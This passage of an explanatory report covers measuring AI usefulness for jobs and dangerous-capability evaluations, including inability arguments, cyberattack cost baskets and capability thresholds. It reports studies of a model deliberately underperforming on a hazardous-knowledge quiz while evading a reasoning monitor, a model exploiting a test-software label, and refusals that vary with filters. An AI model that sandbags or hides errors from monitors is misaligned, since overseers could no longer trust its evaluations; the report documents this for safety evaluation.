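Those models are now old, but a newer benchmark shows a similar gap. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the exam's professional tasks and had a mean score of 42.8%. If a pass means full marks, its mean score on the tasks it failed was again about a quarter of the marks. A different agent with the same model passed fewer tasks, 23.0%, but had a higher mean score, 45.8%. That agent might suit a buyer who wanted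 drafts for people to complete, though a buyer who needed finished work would prefer the Codex agent.

On these two benchmarks, counting only complete results lowers the score by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, about half the size of Opus 5.5's 3.5-to-1 ratio. The comparison is rough because the models and the work differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between the RLI and APEX-Agents comes from the kind of work, the tools and the client's standard, and not only from the requirement for complete results.

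APEX-Agents is probably the closer comparison for the insurer, because most of the insurer's work is reading, calculating and writing. The main exception is the evidence task, where the system has to judge photographs. If the system gets 90% of steps right but a senior handler would send out only half of the finished claims unchanged, the insurer should look at which faults make the other half need changes.

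Even the Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whole projects rather than whole jobs. It excludes work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree a price and work out what a vague request means. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they excluded.

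### Code written and software released

Software is a good place to see whether faster tasks lead to more finished work, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Coding activity reflects how much code programmers write and change. A release is a version that users can install, so it also depends on deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready.

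A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose that coding makes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* ÷ 2.8)

This comes to 1.3 if *c* is about 36%. The remaining 64% of the work would limit the gain, so even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Other possible explanations are that programmers put more into each release or wrote code for experiments they never meant to publish. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller.

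Downloads did not rise as much as activity did either. Some of the new software may be of little use, but people also take time to discover new products and have limited time for new software, even when it is good.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied an earlier stage of the work, following 802 developers at a firm that had ordered output to be doubled with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

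The steady reversal rate is a good result for the firm, because it suggests that the developers didn't reach the target by submitting much worse code. But the number of reversals still grows with the number of changes. If the rate were 3%, a team that went from submitting 100 changes to 200 would have six reversals to deal with instead of three. The rate also includes only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. And some developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests because they had been ordered to produce more.

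The two studies are compatible because a firm can double its code changes without doubling the number of products it releases. Neither figure shows how much customers gained. If the insurer counted only the letters its system drafted, it could report a large increase while claimants waited as long as before. It would learn more by counting the claims it settled and didn't have to reopen within, say, three months.

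### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is the longest-running example of a forecast about a whole job that was based on one of its tasks. In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He predicted that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten-year period ended in November 2026.

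By 2025 the radiology profession had grown. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hospitals were using AI during these years, and regulators had approved hundreds of tools for radiology. Hinton told the Times that his forecast had concerned only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

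Besides interpreting images, radiologists plan scans, advise other doctors, talk to patients and teach. In a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of the interpretation and nobody had to check it, a radiologist working the same hours could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). Whether a hospital would then need fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order when results come back faster.

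The employment figures are weaker evidence about how well AI reads scans. Many approved tools look for a single condition, such as a stroke, and some do worse at hospitals whose equipment or patients differ from those in their training data. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let software report on its own, so hospitals might have kept hiring even if AI had matched radiologists on every image. A test of image reading can show whether a tool does that task well, but someone planning a radiology department also needs to know about demand, the law and the work that fills the other 64% of a radiologist's day.

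### When a deployment doesn't need the whole job

One reason not to make too much of the gap is that it is closing quickly on some tests. The best RLI rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting that pace to 2030, and the rate could double only once more before reaching 100%. But a buyer who rejected AI for design work because of the 2025 results should test it again.

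Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Progress is uneven even in computer work, since Hong found that the same model still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A system can also be worth using when it fails at most of the work. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. This saves money on average if:

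chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking it

If a project is priced at $633, the RLI's average, and an attempt costs the full $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, the AI has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even, not counting the cost of checking its work. A system that succeeds 15.8% of the time would lose money, and one that succeeds 41.3% of the time would save about $111 per project, although it would still fail on most of them. Neither would be worth trying on a $200 project if an attempt still cost $150.

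The calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, which wasn't true of Manus, and that many attempts would use the whole budget. It also assumes that the client can recognise a bad result. A client who accepted GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom would not discover that the 3D model was crude until a builder needed it.

Employers can also change the work to suit the system. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that AI's most important effects may come from firms reorganising their workflows and dividing responsibilities differently between people and machines, and that measures of what AI can do reveal little about these changes. Firms might, for example, need less support work and more people to oversee and check results. Brand and Burnham similarly expect that if systems master the current benchmarks, workers will spend less time carrying out tasks and more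 time planning, delegating and verifying.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients hiring freelancers were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This doesn't prove that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI. But it suggests that the typical freelance project is changing, and a benchmark made of past projects can't measure how well AI does the new ones.

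The insurer's system does badly when a form gives no date for the leak, because somebody has to ring the claimant. If the insurer made the online form require a date, most of those calls would disappear, and a system that can't make phone calls might manage the remaining work. A test based on last year's files would then underestimate the system. The new form could also cause mistakes, since claimants who don't know when the leak began may guess.

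Reorganisation also changes the work left for people. Suppose the insurer has 6,000 simple claims a year that take half an hour each and 4,000 complicated ones that take two hours each. If the system took over every simple claim, it would handle 60% of the claims but save only 27% of the hours (3,000 out of 11,000). The handlers would spend their whole day on complicated claims, and new staff would have no simple ones to learn on. Before deciding how many handlers it needs, the insurer should try the new arrangement with one team for a few weeks and measure how long complicated claims take without simple ones in between.

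## Dividing a route to harm into steps

The insurer divides a job into tasks to find out whether a system can do it. Developers of the most capable models use the same method to check that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. They describe a route to the harm, divide it into steps and test the model on each one. If the model fails at an essential step, they conclude that it doesn't make the harm possible by that route.

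One failed step can be enough to rule out a route to harm, because a route can't succeed more often than its hardest step. But evaluators need to find such a step on every route. If they are 95% sure of a real obstacle on each of ten routes, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right about all ten is about 60%.

### From a failed step to safety

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this reasoning an inability argument. It can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It rests on four main premises:

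1. The steps are necessary. Nobody can cause the harm without completing them.
2. The model fails at least one of them.
3. No person or tool can supply the step that the model fails.
4. The test drew out the model's full ability.

The conclusion also has a time limit, since Clymer and colleagues require that the model stay incapable as people modify it during deployment.

One proposal for supporting the claim that the steps are necessary is to use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. This works only if the red team is about as good at thinking of plans as the users and the model are, an assumption that gets harder to believe as models improve.

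A model may find a route that the testers didn't anticipate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing that model, describes a case from a cybersecurity benchmark. The model received a description of a known software flaw and failed to build a working attack from it. It then recalled a different flaw and used it to reach the same result. An evaluator who recorded only the first failure would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't reach that result.

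Evaluators can't test every route, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking for the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't manage those, the harder routes are probably beyond it too. A proxy task can be easier than the real step for the same reason. In one biology test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra about half of the measurements from an experiment on a well-studied protein and asked it to predict the rest. OpenAI considers this more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder work. An easier item makes a failure more convincing here, provided it still requires the same ability, whereas the insurer wants test items as hard as its real claims.

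The third premise fails if the model can help a person with just the step they can't do. Suppose a route has five steps and somebody can do all of them except the third. A model that can do only the third step would score 20% on the list, yet the two together could complete the route. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evidence that an attacker from one class, working with the model, can't do the proxy task as well as a more capable class could. Evaluators can measure this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model.

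The last premise concerns how hard the developer and the model try. Clymer and colleagues propose training the model on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and counting only the failures that remain. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that other people may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than its developer did when assessing the risk. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a quiz about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment doesn't show that the model would do this without being told to.

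### Why the cautious error reverses

If the insurer hasn't tested a task, it should doubt that the system can do it. But if an evaluator hasn't tested a step towards a weapon, they should doubt that the model is safe, because it may be able to do that step.

| Result | Cautious reading for useful work | Cautious reading for a route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| An untested step | The system may fail at it | The model may succeed at it |
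| A refusal to answer | Failure | Success |
| One success in eight attempts | Too unreliable to use | Able to do it |
| Nine steps out of ten completed | Unfinished work | A person might do the tenth |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes raised its score to 90%, above OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern. The figures correspond to 38 right answers and 16 questions that the model declined to answer fully. Leaving out those 16 would give 86% (38 out of 44). The 90% figure probably overstates the model's knowledge, but a person who got past its refusals would have access to whatever knowledge it has.

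Repeated attempts also need a different formula. The insurer cares about pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed. For a dangerous step, the important figure is the chance that at least one does, which researchers call pass@k. If the chance of success on each independent attempt is *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Even if a model fails all 50 tests, its true success rate could still be about 6%, and an attacker who tried 20 times at that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked and that nobody notices the failed ones and steps in.

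Evaluators can't assume the worst about everything, because precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that protects computer systems from attack.

### Which stages of a cyberattack AI could make cheaper

A model can also increase harm without making anything newly possible. If it makes an existing kind of attack much cheaper, more people may carry it out. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out a method for detecting this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They compare it to measuring inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of typical goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose following the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The method has four stages:

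1. Choose the basket. The researchers studied more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They picked seven kinds of attack that were common, serious and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages of each attack that cost the attacker the most time, effort or skill. For this they used detailed timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost.
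3. Test the model on the bottlenecks, under conditions as realistic as possible.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of attacks.

Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert work, with 60 days on one stage and five on another. A model that halves the time for the long stage saves 30 days. A model that does the short stage perfectly but can't help with anything else saves five. The second model might score higher on a test of separate skills, but a defender would worry more about the first.

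Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, on 50 unpublished challenges in which a model has to find hidden text in a practice computer system. It solved 11: both of the simplest challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and thought that the AI of the time mainly added speed and scale.

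The model's success rate varied widely by skill. It succeeded 40% of the time on challenges about avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time on exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that most testing had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected stages such as avoiding detection. An evaluator using the usual tests would therefore have focused on this model's weakest skill.

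The published results are success rates, and turning them into savings of time or money still takes expert judgement. The model was limited to 30 commands per challenge, so some of its failures may be due to that limit. Current models are far more capable, but the method doesn't depend on the model, and developers can update the basket as attackers change their habits.

### Single challenges and whole attacks

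A model may pass every component test and still fail at the whole attack, because errors accumulate over the steps. To find out how much this matters, evaluators need tests that require several skills in sequence. In some of the challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues used, the model had to reach a broad goal in a simulated network, plan its own approach and adapt to the defences.

Irregular, a security laboratory, gave GPT-6 Astra both kinds of test, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. The model solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges. On ten long scenarios, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. The two sets differ in content as well as length, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure only the difficulty of combining skills.

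The lower figure also understates the risk from an attacker who can try again, because the model completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed six, with an average success rate of 27%. A developer who had relied on the older model's trouble with long attacks would have lost much of that protection with the next model.

Recording partial progress lets evaluators see a model getting closer to a successful attack before it achieves one. ExploitBench, a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, has 16 markers of progress for each flaw. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, gives credit only for a complete attack, and its grader rejects a success if the model used a different flaw from the intended one. That makes sense for measuring one skill, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so evaluators assessing danger should count these rejected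 successes separately.

Two further tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a reported inability can depend on the test. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with strong, up-to-date defences). OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory, with up to 64 AI assistants. The experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 to get past the defences of the official release. Both the targets and the conditions differed between the two tests, so nobody can say which explains the different results. But a developer with only Irregular's results might have concluded that the model could not break into such targets.

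### How developers set a capability level

Developers sort models into capability levels, and each level requires certain safeguards. OpenAI's two main levels are High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people.

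OpenAI believes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it has four tests of troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge. Each has a threshold based on how well experts did. These are GPT-6 Astra's results:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
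| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model passed three of the four thresholds and, as a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat it as High. It would have passed only two if refusals had been counted as failures. OpenAI's conclusion is a judgement, not an average of the scores, and it also draws on outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

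For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and the model did not pass the threshold on any of them. Inferring that the model is safe because it failed these steps depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. OpenAI says setting them was difficult for the three newest tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to revise the methods and the thresholds.

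In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Making either ability sufficient is sensible because each would be dangerous alone.

OpenAI also acted before it was sure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work that used the model but didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. A buyer with promising but incomplete results would have waited before relying on the system.

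OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that help set a level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can more easily see which results the decision is based on. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), that model is Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, was below High in self-improvement.

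Google starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of these paths. It sets an alert threshold below that level to give warning before a model reaches it. If a model reaches none of the critical levels Google tracks, Google considers the risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities the harm requires. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Google may raise an alert threshold if it judges that a model that reached the threshold is still far from the critical level. That may be reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but outsiders need to see the reasons.

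Anthropic relies partly on comparisons between models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, it judged that the model was below its threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, and that it posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5. Comparisons greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. But if the judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, the judgements that depend on it may be wrong too. A model that is weaker on every test could also be stronger at something the tests don't cover.

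### When models pass the tests

An inability argument depends on the model failing a test, so once a model passes a component test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since it may still fail at the whole route. When every new model scores near the top, the test also stops showing whether one is more dangerous than another. OpenAI has retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for this reason and may retire two of the four biology tests in the table.

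Developers can replace existing tests with harder ones, preferably based on unpublished data so that the model can't have seen the answers. Even these tests can give away information about the answers. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some versions of the model under development worked out from a label in the test software that there was only one.

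Evaluators can also simulate longer stretches of work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Such a test covers more of the route than a quiz does, but a simulation can leave out the practical difficulties of laboratory work.

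Developers also use evidence from their own staff. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplemented task-based tests of AI research ability with a staff survey, examples of where the model fell short of the company's researchers, and the trend in its models' general capability. Google may consider how much AI is speeding up its own research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do. This reasoning wouldn't work for weapons, because Google doesn't build them.

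Outside testers also check models, often with little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

Much of this newer evidence covers fewer cases than a benchmark, relies more on judgement, and is harder for others to reproduce. OpenAI's expert-led cybersecurity tests covered one browser and one operating system. The model's success on both was strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but with only two targets, failure would have been weak evidence that the model lacked it.

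When a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable, it has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, and evaluators have to test those safeguards as well. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that only vetted organisations have access to the model because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off, the model rarely refused one type of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A developer that relies on refusals should repeat such tests on each new version, since an update can change what a model refuses without changing its capabilities.

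## From scores to a decision to deploy

The insurer's system decides cover correctly on 95% of test claims. That accuracy may be high enough for drafting decisions that a handler will check, but much too low for sending out refusals without review. The decision to deploy also depends on which claims the system will handle, how many errors the insurer can accept, how serious each kind of error is, how often handlers make the same errors, and how much of the work a person will check.

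A readiness judgement puts these things in writing. For the cover task, it might allow the system to draft decisions on burst-pipe and storm claims of up to £5,000, but require a handler to approve each one before it goes out. It might also permit wrong refusals on at most 0.5% of claims and wrong payments on at most 1%, provided that handlers working alone do no better.

Instead of requiring handler approval, the insurer could let the system decide alone, let handlers consult it but make the decisions themselves, or not use it for cover decisions at all.

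### How many errors to accept

Wrong refusals and wrong payments need separate limits because different people bear the cost. Suppose a wrong payment costs the insurer £3,000, while a wrong refusal costs it nothing unless the claimant complains. If one in four complains and each complaint costs £400 to handle, the average wrong refusal costs the insurer only £100.

If a claim is 95% likely to be valid, refusing it costs the insurer £95 on average (95% of £100) and paying it costs £150 (5% of £3,000), so a system that minimised the insurer's costs would refuse. If the calculation also includes the £3,000 that a wrongly refused family loses, refusing costs £2,945 on average, far more than the £150 for paying, so the system should pay.

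Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set limits when no standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fix and retest the system until those failures stop. For everything else, they can compare the system with its earlier versions, with similar systems or with people doing the same work.

If the insurer fixes a fault and retests the system on the same claims, the system may pass only because the developers corrected how it handles those claims, so the retest should include new ones.

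To compare the system with human handlers, the insurer should have both decide the same claims and have senior staff independently determine the right answers. If the handlers' old decisions are the answer key, the handlers will score 100% by definition. Detecting small differences also takes many claims. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 3,800 claims in each of two separate samples.

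### When checking takes longer than it saves

Having a person check everything seems the safe choice, but it can use up the time that the system saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. In their arrangement, an expert reviews the model's work and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time

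Here *w* is the model's success rate. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. The table does not include the models' own time, which was only a few minutes.

| Success rate (*w*) | Expected time | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 463 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 27% | 404 minutes | 1 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 355 minutes | 1.1 times |
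| 80% | 190 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 129 minutes | 3.1 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 3.7 times |

The arrangement breaks even at a success rate *w* of about 27%, where the time saved, *w* × 404 minutes, equals the 109 minutes of review. Even a perfect model can't make the work more than 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109), because somebody still spends 109 minutes reviewing each result. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times as fast as the experts, but with review and repair the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast.

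Asking for another attempt doesn't help a weak model. Each attempt takes another 109 minutes of review and has the same chance of saving 404 minutes, so the break-even success rate is still 27%. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46, less than half the speed of an expert working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation underestimates the speed-up, since a real user would improve the request after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But a model that fails a task for a lasting reason, such as being unable to read a file, will fail it again.

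The result also depends heavily on what counts as success. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a success only when a grader preferred the model's work to the expert's, but many buyers only need usable work. Only about 29% of GPT-5's losses were unfit for use, which is at most about 18% of all its work. If usable work counts as success, a success rate of 82% in the same formula gives a speed-up of 2.2 instead of 1.1.

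Using averages can make the saving look larger than it is, because models tend to fail on the longer tasks. Suppose half of an office's tasks take 100 minutes and a model succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 20%. The average task takes 404 minutes and the average success rate is 40%, which gives an expected time of 351 minutes per task with the model. Calculating the short and long tasks separately gives an average of 412 minutes, so the model would slow the office down compared with the 404 minutes its tasks take now. The insurer should do the calculation separately for simple and complicated claims.

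The review time is also uncertain, because it comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work, and somebody who has to sign a document may read it more slowly. The formula also leaves out the time that firms already spend reviewing people's work, which makes the model look worse than it should.

### Errors that the reviewer misses

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every bad result, but missed catastrophic mistakes could cost more than the model saves. By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, an average task cost $361 in expert time, and using GPT-5 with review and repair cut that cost by a factor of 1.18, saving about $55. At most about 1.8% of GPT-5's results were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, about 0.18% of tasks would end in a catastrophic mistake, and the saving would disappear if each one cost more than about $31,000. A wrong medical diagnosis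 could easily cost that much, though a badly designed slide deck would not.

For the insurer, missed errors matter more than time. Suppose each decision about cover costs £10 in a handler's time, and handlers get 2% of these decisions wrong. The system gets 5% wrong, and reviewing each of its decisions costs £4 in time. Any wrong decision that goes out costs £3,000. A handler who catches an error redoes the decision correctly.

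| Arrangement | Handler time per claim | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler alone | £10.00 | £60.00 | £70.00 |
| System alone | £0 | £150.00 | £150.00 |
| System, and review catches 80% of errors | £4.40 | £30.00 | £34.40 |
| System, and review catches 50% of errors | £4.25 | £75.00 | £79.25 |

With good review, the system and handler together do better than either alone, but with poor review they do worse than the handler alone, although the handler still spends less time. The costs are equal when handlers catch about 56% of errors, so the insurer can't choose this mode of use until it has measured its handlers' catch rate. It should measure again after a few months, since a handler who has approved 300 correct drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

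### A rubric that assigns a mode of use

Li and Ye give a procedure for choosing the mode for IT work in financial services. An analyst first records each task in eight fields: identifier, name, who does it, inputs, steps, outputs, constraints and the other tasks it depends on. Li and Ye call this the T-IPO model. Each output needs a test for when it is finished, and the analyst stops dividing a task when nobody would use the smaller pieces separately.

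Experts then rate the task from 1 to 5 on the five dimensions of a rubric called LARA (LLM Agent Readiness Assessment):

| Dimension | A rating of 1 | A rating of 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | Remembering | Evaluating or creating | 1 |
| Data dependency | One structured source | Live and unstructured outside data | 1 |
| Interaction diversity | Independent work | Political negotiation between organisations | 1 |
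| Compliance sensitivity | No compliance rules | Errors may bring legal liability | 1.5 |
| Innovation requirement | Filling in a template | A breakthrough solution | 1 |

The score is the weighted mean of the five ratings. With *D*₁ to *D*₅ for the ratings in the order of the table:

score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + 1.5*D*₄ + *D*₅) ÷ 5.5

The score determines how the firm should use an agent for the task. Li and Ye applied the rubric to 127 tasks at a Chinese securities firm, with these results:

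| Score | Mode of use | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | The agent works alone and a person checks 5% of the results | 47.2% |
| Above 2, up to 3 | The agent drafts and a person approves everything | 34.6% |
| Above 3, up to 4 | A person leads and the agent assists | 12.6% |
| Above 4 | A person does the work | 5.5% |

A weighted mean lets easy features offset a serious legal risk. A task rated highest for compliance and lowest for everything else would score 2.1, so an agent could draft it. Li and Ye therefore added a floor that requires a person to lead if compliance is rated 4 or 5, whatever the total. Suppose the insurer rated its cover task 3, 2, 1, 4 and 1. The score would be 13 ÷ 5.5, or 2.4, which would let the system draft decisions for approval, but the 4 for compliance would require a handler to lead.

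Twelve experts, nine of whom worked in financial services, agreed on the weights over three rounds. Evaluators at a bank later recommended a compliance weight of 1.8 to 2. Li and Ye expect other industries to choose their own weights and then reset the boundaries between levels. Tasks close to a boundary go to the level with more human involvement.

People seem to apply the rubric consistently. Agreement among three senior architects was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At three other institutions it was between 0.72 and 0.78, including 0.75 at an insurer. When two teams separately divided the same area of work into tasks, their lists overlapped by 85%. This is encouraging, given how little evidence there is on whether analysts divide work alike.

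There is little evidence on whether the levels predict how well an agent will do, and agreement doesn't show that they do. Li and Ye report success rates that fall across the first three levels, but the rates measure different things. The 95% is the share of tasks that agents completed, the 70% concerns the quality of drafts, and the 40% concerns useful suggestions. All 120 documented runs came from six tasks in the easiest level, with 20 runs each.

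The average for those six tasks also hides the agent's poor performance on one of them. Four of the six failures occurred in packaging software, when an old system supplied a file in an unexpected format. The agent therefore succeeded on only 80% of the packaging runs, although the task had a very low score of 1.36. A person who checked 5% of the results would see five of the first 100. If the failure rate stayed at 20%, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were fine. Spot checks can reveal a problem over time, but nearly all the errors would get through in the meantime.

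An agent's reliability also depends on how it is set up. On the same six tasks, agents completed 75% of runs with ordinary written instructions and 95% with instructions based on the eight-field record. A task's rating doesn't change with better instructions, so a firm can't predict how reliable its agent will be from the rating alone. Li and Ye partly accept this. They describe tasks at the easiest level as candidates for a trial, and a task that fails moves up to the level where a person approves everything. They also recommend rating tasks again every six months and after any major model upgrade.

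The insurer could use such a rubric to decide which tasks to try first and how much supervision to start with, but it would still need its own task scores.

### Approval for a stated use

Other fields have long tied approval to a particular use. For automated vehicles, SAE International's standard J3016 defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, places, weather and times of day. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping at first covered speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

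The regulation also requires the car to ask the driver to take over when the conditions end, and to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. The insurer needs a similar rule, because its system will sometimes receive claims outside its approved use. If 5% of claims are of types the system isn't approved for, and it recognises 80% of those and passes them to a handler, it will still handle 1% of all claims, or 100 in every 10,000, that it should have passed on. Recognising unsuitable claims is therefore a separate task that needs its own test items.

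The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "context of use" for the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI in decisions about drugs, the FDA proposed that developers first state the question and the context of use, then assess the risk, and then plan how to show that the model is credible. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

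One of the FDA's examples is a model that predicts which drug trial participants are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction, so that they can go home instead of staying in hospital. If the model alone decides who goes home, both its influence and the consequences are high, so it needs strong evidence. The insurer's cover check has less influence if a handler reads the policy before seeing the system's answer. The insurer could then accept weaker test results, although it would save less time.

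The EU AI Act of 2024 relies on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales statements all help determine that purpose. A provider that advertised a claims system as able to settle claims by itself could hardly argue that it had intended the system only for drafting.

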